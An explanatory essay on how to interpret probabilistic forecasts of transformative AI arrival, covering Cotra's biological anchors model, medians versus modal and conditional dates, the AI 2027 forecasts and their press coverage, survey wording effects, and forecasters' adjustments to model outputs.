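# How to read probabilistic forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive: medians, soft bounds and the burden of proof

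## What a timeline model calculates

An AI timeline model calculates, for each future date, the probability that artificial intelligence of some stated power will exist by then. Funders and researchers use such models to judge how soon they need to prepare for the technology, but they disagree about how to read the results. Some take the central date as a best guess. Others treat it as a date by which the technology will probably have arrived. Still others think that so large a claim needs more evidence, and that the date should therefore be later.

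Ajeya Cotra's influential draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimated when developers would be able to afford to train a transformative AI system. It used the human brain and its evolution as reference points for how much computation the training would take. Cotra wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. In the accompanying post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she called the estimates "very much in flux" and warned that the conclusions did not represent the foundation's institutional view.

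### Three terms

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the industrial revolution. Cotra tied this to economic growth. A transformative system would raise the prevailing growth rate about tenfold, so that the world economy would double in roughly four years. She thought far cheaper systems could probably automate, or greatly speed up, more than 5% of the economically valuable work people do, but that alone would not meet this standard.

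Cumulative probability is the probability that the event has happened by a given date. The biological anchors model, as it stood in 2020, gave these values:

| Date | Cumulative probability of TAI |
|---|---|
| 2030 | about 8% |
| 2036 | about 17% |
| 2050 | about 47% |
| 2100 | about 78% |

The figures never fall as the date moves later, and the difference between two rows is the probability that TAI arrives between those dates, which is 30% for the years from 2036 to 2050. The remaining 22% covers arrival after 2100 and the possibility that TAI never arrives. The median date, here 2052, is when the cumulative probability reaches 50%.

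Effective compute is the amount of computation in a training run multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. Computation is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Suppose a developer spends 10²⁵ FLOP on a run, and its algorithms need only a quarter of the computation that 2020 algorithms needed for the same result. The run then amounts to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute in 2020 terms. A forecaster can therefore fix the compute required for transformative AI once, at 2020 algorithms, and count all later algorithmic progress as growth in the effective compute available to developers. Cotra instead lowered the requirement as algorithms improved, but the two methods give the same comparison between required and available compute.

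### How much computation training would need

In 2020, nobody could directly measure how much computation a transformative system would need. Cotra reasoned that the human brain proves general intelligence is possible, and that the computation that went into producing a brain is some guide to the amount. She set out six hypotheses because there is no single correct way to count that computation.

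The lifetime hypothesis estimates the computation needed for training from what one brain performs while a child grows up. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this estimate about a thousandfold, partly because the things people build tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. The evolution hypothesis instead counts the computation performed by the brains of all animals since the first neurons, which is about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Training AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, took less computation than this estimate implies for one second of evolutionary history.

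The remaining hypotheses start from the size of the model. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would run at about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central estimate for the brain. A subjective second is the time in which the model handles as much material as a person does in one second; for a language model, three or four words. The computation for training is then a product:

training FLOP = F × H × N

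F is the compute needed to run the model, 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. N is the number of training examples, which grows somewhat less than proportionally with the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the network). H is the effective horizon length, the subjective time that must pass before one can tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. For learning to write grammatical English, H may be close to the length of a word. If a system has to learn how to pick up new skills over months, as people do, H may be months or years.

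Cotra called the horizon, H, her biggest source of uncertainty. She split it into short, medium and long ranges, each spanning a factor of a thousand: one second to about 17 minutes, 17 minutes to about 12 days, and 12 days to about 32 years. Because H multiplies everything else, each step up raises the estimated training compute by a factor of a thousand or slightly more. Her genome hypothesis keeps a long horizon but cuts the number of parameters to 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes in the human genome, on the reasoning that evolution searched among compact genomes rather than whole brains.

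| Hypothesis | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these suffices | not estimated | 10% |

Each median comes from a wide distribution. Cotra trimmed the lower ends, reasoning that if a run the size of AlphaStar's (about 10²³ FLOP) or a little larger were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model or at least made a great deal of money trying. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution, raising its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP, and about 10% of the short-horizon distribution.

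The weights are Cotra's judgements rather than figures from a dataset, and she wrote that they depend on intuitions that may differ from person to person. She thought it 90% likely that the evolution amount or less would be enough with 2020 algorithms, and 80% likely that the long-horizon amount or less would be. She then divided the 80% among the hypotheses that require less computation, according to how plausible each seemed to her. She could see someone defending 75% instead of 90%, and a figure closer to a third instead of 80%.

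### How much computation a developer can afford

The other half of the model projects the largest training run that anyone could pay for, based on the price of computation, the money a developer is willing to spend, and the efficiency of algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a long blog review of the report, gives the starting point as 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020. At that price, a run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars.

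Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years and level off after a millionfold fall. She assumed that spending on a single training run would be one billion dollars in 2025 and double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, and she cited the Manhattan Project as one precedent for spending on that scale. She also assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, up to a limit that varies by hypothesis. Hernandez and Brown had measured a doubling every sixteen months in image recognition, but Cotra expected slower gains on a newer and harder problem. She admitted, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes, that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component, and that estimate later proved the furthest off.

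If spending on the largest training run doubles every two years from $1 billion in 2025, it reaches about $180 billion in 2040. A dollar then buys 256 times as much computation as in 2020, so the run uses roughly 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If algorithms double in efficiency every two and a half years, they contribute another factor of 256, which brings effective compute to about 10³³ FLOP. That is about a hundred times the median requirement under the short-horizon hypothesis, but only about one twenty-fifth of the requirement under the medium-horizon hypothesis.

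At these rates, effective compute grows tenfold about every two and a half years, then about every four years once spending reaches its ceiling and can grow only with the economy. An error of a factor of ten in the requirement therefore shifts the date by only a few years, so hypotheses that differ by thirteen orders of magnitude can still produce a forecast spanning decades rather than millennia.

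### The weighted sum

What remains is to put the two halves together. For any year Y, take each hypothesis in turn, find the probability that its requirement is no larger than the effective compute affordable in that year, multiply by the weight of the hypothesis, and add up the results:

P(Y) = w₁ × P(R₁ ≤ E(Y)) + w₂ × P(R₂ ≤ E(Y)) + …

Here w is the weight on a hypothesis, R is the computation required under it, and E(Y) is the effective compute a developer can afford in year Y.

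A toy case with invented numbers illustrates the sum. The hypothesis that training needs comparatively little computation has a weight of 60%, and the hypothesis that it needs far more has a weight of 30%. The remaining 10% goes to the possibility that neither is right, and adds nothing to the sum in any year.

| Year | Requirement affordable if cheap | Requirement affordable if expensive | Total, weights 60% and 30% | Total, weights 30% and 60% |
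|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% | 0% | 12% | 6% |
| 2040 | 60% | 10% | 39% | 24% |
| 2050 | 90% | 40% | 66% | 51% |

With the original weights, the total for 2040 is 0.6 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 39%, and the cumulative probability passes 50% around 2044. The last column swaps the two weights, which moves the median to just before 2050, nearly six years later, with the same assumptions about prices, budgets and algorithms. Even with unlimited computation, the total would reach only 90%, because the other 10% of the weight went to neither hypothesis.

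Cotra's model has the same ceiling for the same reason. If a transformative system needs more computation than the evolution hypothesis implies, the model assumes that TAI won't arrive this century. Cotra described this assumption as somewhat conservative. It accounts for nearly half of the 22% probability that the model assigns to dates after 2100.

### The results of 2020

The full calculation gave a 10% probability by 2031, 50% by 2052 and a little under 80% by 2100. Other figures are in circulation, but most of the differences are trivial. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. For 2036, the model's curve gives about 17%, while the report's text gives a best guess of 18%. In 2022, when Cotra moved her median to about 2040, she gave her earlier figure for 2036 as 15%. Holden Karnofsky, a head of Open Philanthropy, gives "more than 10%" by 2036 and a median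 around 2055 in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers.

Some summaries also contain errors or round more loosely. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, an illustrated guide from a research institute that tracks trends in AI, puts 15% on the short horizon and 20% on the long one, the reverse of what Cotra wrote. The median requirement for the short horizon is 10³¹ FLOP in Cotra's text, 10³² in Epoch AI's and 10³⁰ in Astral Codex Ten's. A difference such as 15% in one place and 18% in another does not reflect a disagreement about AI.

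The choice of inputs matters much more. Cotra published a late ("conservative") and an early ("aggressive") variant alongside her best guess. Her plausible medians ranged from about 2040 to about 2090. She thought that probabilities from about 2% to 45% might be defensible for transformative AI arriving by 2036, and from about 60% to 90% for its arriving by 2100.

Astral Codex Ten changed several inputs in the published spreadsheet. It raised the weight on the lifetime hypothesis to 20%, dropped the genome hypothesis, cut the spending ceiling to 0.1% of GDP, lowered economic growth from 3% to 2%, and slowed the fall in prices to a halving every three and a half years, but sped up algorithmic progress to a doubling every year and a half. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065. It stayed fairly stable partly because some of the changes offset one another, so the test doesn't show much about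 what would happen if every input were wrong in the same direction.

Epoch's Direct Approach, which *Timelines to Transformative AI* presents alongside Cotra's model, estimates the requirement from scaling laws (the measured relation between a model's computation and its performance) instead of from biology. Other models drop the requirement and extend a trend in the length of task that AI systems can complete. One such extrapolation, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), put 80% reliability on month-long tasks about four years away.

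### Affordable is not the same as built

In Cotra's model, P(Y) is the probability that some developer could afford the computation for a transformative training run by year Y. Karnofsky says readers can "roughly" take the curve as the probability that TAI exists by then. The actual probability could be lower, because a developer with enough computation still has to hire researchers, run experiments and find some way to give the system an enormous number of tries at the hardest tasks. Karnofsky allows that this last part may prove prohibitively difficult. The probability could also be higher, because someone may find a cheaper method than brute-force training, or many specialised systems may together do the work of the single system in the model.

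Cotra thought the model probably overstated the chance of TAI in the near term, when unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could intervene, and understated it in the long term, when researchers would have had time to find other routes. According to Astral Codex Ten, she saw arguments for treating the model's date as an upper bound and as a lower bound, and compromised by treating it as a central estimate. That compromise is a judgement about the model, not part of its calculation. A reader given only "50% by 2052" therefore can't tell whether it is the probability of an affordable training run or of TAI itself, or whether it is anyone's best guess.

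## Median, mode and conditional dates

A timeline model produces a curve of probabilities, but people usually quote a single year from it. They can choose that year in several ways, which can give answers a decade apart on the same curve. Some published years also apply only if a condition is met, and other people tend to leave out the condition when they repeat the year.

### Choosing one year

In this invented example, a forecaster is certain that TAI will arrive by 2100 but very unsure when.

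| Arrival | Probability | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 15% | 25% |
| 2029 | 12% | 37% |
| 2030 | 9% | 46% |
| 2031 | 7% | 53% |
| 2032–2040 | 22% | 75% |
| 2041–2060 | 15% | 90% |
| 2061–2100 | 10% | 100% |

The modal year is the single year with the highest probability, here 2028. The median date, when the cumulative probability reaches 50%, falls in 2031. The mean, the probability-weighted average of all possible years, is about 2039. TAI can't arrive before today but could arrive very late, so the distribution is right-skewed and the three dates differ. Although 2028 is the most likely single year, the forecaster gives a 75% chance that TAI will not have arrived by the end of it.

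The mean depends heavily on the most distant dates. If the last 10% of the probability were in the year 3000 instead of 2061–2100, the mean would rise to about 2131, while the mode and the median would not change. If that 10% stood for the possibility that TAI never arrives, the mean would not exist, because "never" has no year to average. Averaging only over the futures in which TAI arrives gives 2034, five years earlier than the original mean, even though the forecaster has become more doubtful that TAI will arrive. The median is still a year unless "never" has more than half of the probability.

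Averaging many people's answers has the same problem. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. One question was in how many years there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 20 years, but a few enormous answers raised the mean to 1,310 years. For a question about automating every occupation, the median was 70 years and the mean about 784,000.

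A fourth date comes from running a forecasting model once, with every uncertain input, such as the speed of algorithmic progress, set to its median. Forecasters can also run the model thousands of times with different input values and take the median of the resulting dates. AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, calls the result of the single run the "arrival date with median parameters" in its January 2026 post *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and notes that it sometimes differs significantly from the median of the simulations.

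Suppose a project has two stages, one after the other, and each independently takes one, two or six years with equal probability. If both stages take their median time, the project takes four years. But the nine equally likely combinations give totals of 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years, whose median is seven. The four-year figure is lower because it assumes that neither stage takes six years, although the chance that at least one does is five in nine.

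### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed story in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and within about a year far surpass people at every cognitive task. At publication, the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of 2028 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the group defines as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His co-author Eli Lifland had a median of 2031. Many readers nevertheless took the title as the authors' central forecast.

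Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the group began drafting in early 2024. It had moved later by the time of publication, but Lifland explained in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that shifting the story's events by a year or two would have required a lot of rewriting. He added that basically everyone on the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to the modal year.

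A forecast's mode and median can easily be two years apart. In early 2026, the mode of Kokotajlo's distribution for AGI was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance to dates after 2050.

When the group released a new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers reported that the authors had pushed back their prediction. The AI Futures Project replied with a list of errors:

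- The *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* implied that the authors had been confident of reaching some milestone, such as AGI, in 2027.
- The *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared the old modal year with the new model's arrival date with median parameters. The *Washington Post* also compared the old modal year with Kokotajlo's new medians.
- The same four papers presented the date shown by default on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view. It came from Lifland's parameters.

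Kokotajlo and Lifland had both moved their medians later, but by less than these comparisons suggest. If a year given without a month means the middle of that year, Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved about three and a half, from 2031 to January 2035. Measuring from 2027 to Lifland's new median gives seven and a half years, more than twice either man's actual change.

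The authors took some of the blame because they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. They also changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's parameters. They told a commenter on the LessWrong forum copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that they had written to each publication. One replied and denied that anything was wrong.

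There is a separate dispute over whether the scenario should have been set in 2027. One critic called the choice "a bit disingenuous" because, with medians of 2028 and 2031, the natural setting would have been 2029 or 2030. The critic argued that even 2030 sounds startlingly soon to most of the public, and that people may dismiss the whole warning if 2027 passes uneventfully. Lifland answered that a scenario may use the mode, as long as the date falls roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles of the authors' distribution and they are open about the choice. He also saw some value in telling people that things could get strange very soon.

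Another reader objected that a story written by choosing the most likely next step each time need not be the most likely story overall. It will probably run too fast, because a step that goes badly can add years, while one that goes better than expected can save only a little time. Lifland replied that the group had not worked so mechanically and that by "mode" he meant only the most likely year for one milestone, a superhuman coder. But he has described a similar problem. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, it most likely won't happen in any given month, but a story that assumes this every month for three years leaves out an event with a 67% chance of happening at least once. On AXRP he said that the group probably should have included more such surprises.

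A story has to be set in some year, and the modal year is a reasonable choice. But a year in a title isn't labelled as a mode, and the newspapers' mistakes suggest that readers will take it as the date by which the authors expect the event. One commenter still defended the title, arguing that the alternatives would have attracted less attention.

### Forecasts with a condition

A conditional forecast holds only if some stated condition is met. To get back to an ordinary probability, one has to multiply by the probability of the condition:

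P(arrival by Y) = P(condition) × P(arrival by Y, given the condition) + P(no condition) × P(arrival by Y, given no condition)

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a conditional forecast. In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate forecasting record). It first asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists, and then asked when this would happen, assuming that it does.

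AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability of agreement before 2100. Assuming agreement by then, the median expert gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

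It would be easy to report that experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050. But the condition excludes every future in which the panel does not agree before 2100, so the second term in the formula is zero for any date before then:

| Year | Probability, given agreement before 2100 | Multiplied by 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The unconditional median therefore falls between 2050 and 2065, or at about 2057 if the probability grows evenly between those years. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a conditional median of 2047, so their unconditional probability by 2047 is also roughly 40%.

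These products are approximate because the institute published the median answer to each question, and multiplying two medians doesn't always give the median of the panellists' own products. Suppose three panellists put the chance of AGI arriving before 2100 at 100%, 80% and 30%, and the chance of it arriving by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 20%, 50% and 90%. The medians multiply to 40%, but the panellists' own products are 20%, 40% and 27%, whose median is 27%. Multiplying the medians gives the exact answer when the panellists most confident that AGI will come also expect it soonest. That seems more likely than the reverse, so the products of the institute's medians are probably close.

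The condition also affects comparisons between forecasts. The biological anchors model's median of 2052 is unconditional, so it can't be compared directly with the panel's conditional date of 2050. If we count only the futures in which the model puts TAI before 2100, its median moves to about 2046. The panel's date is about five years later than the model's on either basis, though the two also concern different milestones. A panel may take some years to agree that AGI exists, and AGI may exist for some years before it transforms the economy.

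The AI Futures Project added another condition in August 2026, when it stated that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow AI down, for example. This had been unclear even within the group, because its supporting documents implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns while some of the authors explicitly assumed there would be none. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Anyone comparing those medians with later ones has to separate changes in the forecasters' views from changes in their assumptions.

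The condition can matter a good deal to readers who want to know when the event will actually happen. Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. If a reader sees a 25% chance of a slowdown severe enough to rule it out before 2035, those figures fall to 45% and 60%, and the median moves from before January 2030 to late 2031.

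The group considers the conditional forecast more informative than a guess at how much governments will intervene. It is the right forecast for someone deciding whether to slow AI down, because it describes what happens if nobody does. It is less suited to someone who wants to know how long there is to prepare. A commenter raised a similar point with Cotra, whose 2020 report also left out events that might halt normal progress. He wrote that if regulation delays TAI by 20 years, forecasts that assume no slowdown will have omitted one of the most important factors, but that they aren't misleading as long as the forecaster states that assumption.

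### What a median of 2040 leaves out

Even an unconditional median is only one point on the curve. In 2022 Cotra moved her median for TAI from about 2050 to about 2040, mainly because she had reduced what she required a model to do. She had pictured a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. She now thought a model would only need to automate most machine learning work, because systems that sped up AI research many times over would soon lead to systems that could automate the rest of science.

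A model that mainly writes code might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person does, which made it more plausible that training over short horizons, which takes less computation, would be enough. She had also underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. At the growth rates in her original model, that correction alone makes the date about two and a half years earlier.

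Cotra's new forecast put the probability of transformative AI at about 10% by 2026, 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. She called these numbers volatile and said she would not be surprised by significant movements. The probability is spread unevenly, averaging almost 4 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040 but only 1 point a year from 2040 to 2050.

| Period | Probability in the period | Average per year | Chance in the period, if TAI has not yet arrived |
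|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–2030 | 5% | 1.25% | 6% |
| 2030–2036 | 20% | 3.3% | 24% |
| 2036–2040 | 15% | 3.75% | 23% |
| 2040–2050 | 10% | 1% | 20% |

Commenters objected that this curve gives TAI a lower yearly chance in the late 2020s than in the preceding four years, for which the 10% by 2026 implied roughly 2.5% a year. They also objected that the yearly chance falls from 3.75% to 1% after 2040. One of them wrote that if TAI had not arrived by 2040, he would expect a chance much greater than 20% that it would come in the following ten years.

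Cotra replied that a high yearly probability followed by a lower one was not necessarily a mistake. Spending on training was rising quickly because it had started from a low level. If that growth failed to produce TAI, developers would at some point in the 2040s or 2050s be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would struggle to keep increasing it at the same pace. Inputs would then grow more slowly, and the yearly probability of TAI would fall. The commenter accepted this but pointed out that a sharp drop makes sense only if one is quite sure that the slowdown will come around 2040, and that someone unsure of its timing should spread the drop over many years.

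He seems to be right about that, and Cotra had already acknowledged that her numbers would shift if she reflected more. Her explanation also doesn't account for the dip before 2030, when spending would still have been rising fast. Readers can't see any of this from her median of 2040. A forecaster with the same median and a smooth curve could disagree with her considerably about 2030 and 2050.

### When the early years pass

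The shape of the curve also determines how far the median moves as time passes. Cotra's 10% by 2026 is probability that she assigned to dates now almost behind us. If the year ends without TAI, those futures drop out, and the remaining 90% has to be scaled up to 100%:

P(arrival by Y, given no arrival by the end of 2026) = (P(arrival by Y) − 10%) ÷ 90%

Her 35% by 2036 becomes 25 ÷ 90, or about 28%. Her 50% by 2040 becomes 44%, and her 60% by 2050 becomes 56%. The new median is about 2045, when her original curve reached 55%, because (55 − 10) ÷ 90 is one half.

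Non-arrival alone therefore moves the median five years later, even though Cotra had always thought non-arrival 90% likely. The shift is so large because her curve is nearly flat after 2040. The median has to move past another five percentage points of probability, which takes five years at 1 point a year. At the late-2030s rate of 3.75 points a year, it would have taken less than a year and a half.

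But 2045 isn't what Cotra's 2022 view implies about TAI today, because the calculation uses only the fact that TAI did not arrive in the past four years. A full update would also consider how capable AI systems became, how much companies spent and how quickly algorithms improved, since those observations are more probable in some of the remaining futures than in others.

Between 2020 and 2022, Cotra raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, which triples the odds. As she noted, this implies that what she had observed and worked out in the meantime was three times as likely if TAI comes by 2036 as if it doesn't.

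A smaller factor would reverse the shift to 2045. If the events of 2022 to 2026 were twice as likely in a world where TAI arrives between 2027 and 2040 as in one where it arrives later or never, the 44% chance of arrival by 2040 rises to about 62%, and the median falls to about 2038. The factor of two is invented, but it shows that moderate evidence can outweigh the effect of several years passing without TAI. Astral Codex Ten remarks that Cotra's dates are "probably even shorter now" than in 2022.

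Lifland's record follows the same pattern. Between 2021 and April 2025, his median for AGI moved from 2060 to 2031, even though AGI had not arrived in those four years. His reasons included unexpectedly fast progress on benchmarks and the results of new timeline models.

### How the question is worded

So far we have taken the forecaster's probabilities as given. When they come from a survey, the wording of the question can move the median by decades. In the 2023 survey that Adamczewski analysed, half of the researchers received a probability and had to name the number of years (the fixed-probability wording). The other half received a number of years and had to name the probability (the fixed-year wording). For machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median answers were:

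| Wording | 10% probability | 50% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probability | in 5 years | in 20 years |
| Fixed year | in 10 years | in 40 years |

Researchers asked about fixed years gave 30% for the 20-year mark, compared with 50% from the other group. The same effect appears throughout the survey, including in questions about single occupations such as retail sales.

The wording of the milestone matters even more. In the survey's published results, the combined forecast reaches 50% in 2047 for automating all tasks, but only in 2110 for automating all occupations. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so consistent answers would not put the occupations 63 years later. Adamczewski found that the 2047 figure has circulated far more widely than the 2110 one. He combined the two sets of answers and got a median of 2073, though he had very little confidence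 in his method.

The survey is three years old, and many people have since changed their forecasts. But the effect of wording is still a reason not to read too much into small differences between later polls. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to name years, as did the fixed-probability wording that produced the earlier dates in the 2023 survey. If its panellists respond to wording in the same way, asking them for the probability of AGI by 2050 might have produced an answer below 40%.

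### Stating a range

Adamczewski recommends giving at least two points on the curve instead of the median alone. For the 2023 survey, that means a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Where there is room, he would also show how much respondents disagree. The middle half gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for full automation by 2048.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people disagree widely, and anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that almost everyone who disagrees sees things less clearly. Many of these well-informed people hold very broad distributions themselves. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, but his 80% interval for AGI (from the date with a 10% cumulative probability to the date with 90%) runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. For superintelligence,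 his interval is 2027 to 2195 and Lifland's is 2028 to 2165. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an interval from three years away to a hundred. He uses the term for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

Ord thinks that a single number hides most of this. If Kokotajlo says "four years", listeners will hear "between three and five", and they will feel entitled to complain if nothing has happened by then. Ord instead divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential terms: 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. The next term is the most likely, but a government that planned only for that term would be unprepared in nearly two-thirds of cases.

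This affects how people should spend their time. Ord estimates that it takes about five years to plan, write and publish a book and for it to have some influence. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only about a fifth. He recommends that governments do more to prepare for early arrival, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk undervalue projects that take five years or longer to pay off.

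Not everyone who accepts broad distributions draws that conclusion. One commenter, who gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, argued that most people should still concentrate on early arrival. He said that early arrival is more dangerous, and that it is easier to plan for because less will have changed by then. He also thinks that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI takes longer, while the reverse is less often true. Two people with identical probabilities could still disagree about this, because the question is where work does the most good.

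Another commenter doubted that ordinary listeners can make sense of a distribution. When he told friends that transformative AI "could well be between 2030 and 2040", they seemed to find the answer too vague to help. Someone else proposed giving the dates by which the chance of arrival reaches 25%, 50% and 75%, much as American universities publish the range of test scores among the students they admit. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This takes hardly longer to say than a single year, and it distinguishes a possible date from a probable one.

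## The model's output and the forecaster's own estimate

Someone who builds a timeline model has two probabilities for any date, the one the model calculates and the one they believe after weighing the model's output with everything else they know. Forecasters often call the second their "all-things-considered" estimate. The median arrival date can be the same under both or differ by years.

### From affordable computation to a belief

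In 2020, Cotra distinguished her model's output from her own estimate. In her report, which Karnofsky quotes at length in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, she warned that the model is "not directly estimating the probability of transformative AI", only the chance that enough computation will be attainable if algorithms, spending and prices follow a "business-as-usual" course. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, she called the affordability of that computation a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI, which she used because it was concrete enough to give a median.

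The model's probabilities were a proxy, and she made a separate decision to treat them as "a rough central estimate" of when TAI will arrive. She admitted that she was mentally combining many considerations that a fully transparent analysis would handle one by one. Some of her technical advisers thought the probabilities were too low. The model's median of about 2050 was also her own only because she had decided not to adjust it.

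On AXRP she said the uncertainty about how to adjust the model's output was considerable but smaller than the uncertainty within the model, whose estimate of the computation needed spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

Other people reached different estimates from the same output. Karnofsky's own median was around 2060, and he knew several people who had read the report and expected TAI within 15 years. *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* lists the other forecasts he combined with the model. One of them, semi-informative priors, starts from general facts such as how long people have been working on AI, and largely ignores how the systems work. The last row below is Karnofsky's overall estimate, which Lifland later quoted to describe his own view in 2021.

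| Forecast | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Biological anchors model | more than 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky overall | more than 10% | about 50% | about two-thirds |

### Lifland's corrections

Since April 2025, Lifland has published both the model's median and his own, along with his reasons for the difference. Two versions of the model behind AI 2027 gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, an AI that would help a company as much as having thirty copies of each of its programmers, all as good as its best one and working thirty times as fast. Lifland's own median was 2030. According to the AI Futures Project, he gave some weight to the possibility that the model was muddled, had a poor framework or left out important factors. He also thought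 other models and rules of thumb pointed to later dates.

The old model did contain mistakes. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the group introduced a replacement and compared it with one of the old versions. With every input set to Lifland's median, the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The group attributed about two of those five years to a smaller speed-up from AI systems less capable than a superhuman coder. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to software research, and a bug had exaggerated how much such systems would help. The other three years came from revised inputs, slower projected growth in computation and staff, and the computation that experiments use. If the new model is correct, Lifland was right to move the date later but should have moved it further.

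He corrected the new model as well, but this time in both directions:

| Milestone | Model's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| AGI | about mid-2036 | January 2035 |

The forecaster's own estimate for the arrival of the automated coder was about a year and a half later than the model's, mainly because the model might contain mistakes he hadn't found. He made less allowance for such mistakes than before because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly. He also suspected that a shortage of suitable training data could slow progress, whereas in the model, data improves in step with algorithms.

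He placed AGI about a year and a half earlier than the model did because he thought it underestimated the pace of progress once AI systems could do the coding. The model leaves out the possibility that these systems will then automate the design and production of hardware, and later much of the wider economy. The two corrections cut the time between the medians from about five and a half years to two and a half. Someone who knew only about the first correction, and applied it to AGI as well, would get 2038 instead of 2035.

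Kokotajlo set his dates for both coding and AI research one year later than the model's out of caution, although his intuition favored earlier dates. He found it hard to believe that an automated coder was more than five years away, but decided that this intuition was probably wrong and mostly followed the model. He also gave more probability to upheaval within a year and to a wait of several decades.

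### The updates of 2026

In April, both men moved their dates earlier. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in how the model set the computation needed for an automated coder. The model extrapolated the length of task that AI systems can complete, but nobody knows what length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does. Kokotajlo had raised this problem in December as a reason not to trust the model too much.

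The group added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up their programmers. The uplift method extrapolates the amount by which this factor exceeds 1. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, that amount is 0.5, and doubling it twice would bring them to three times their unaided speed. The group's dates moved only slightly earlier, but the model now included a doubt that they had previously handled by judgement.

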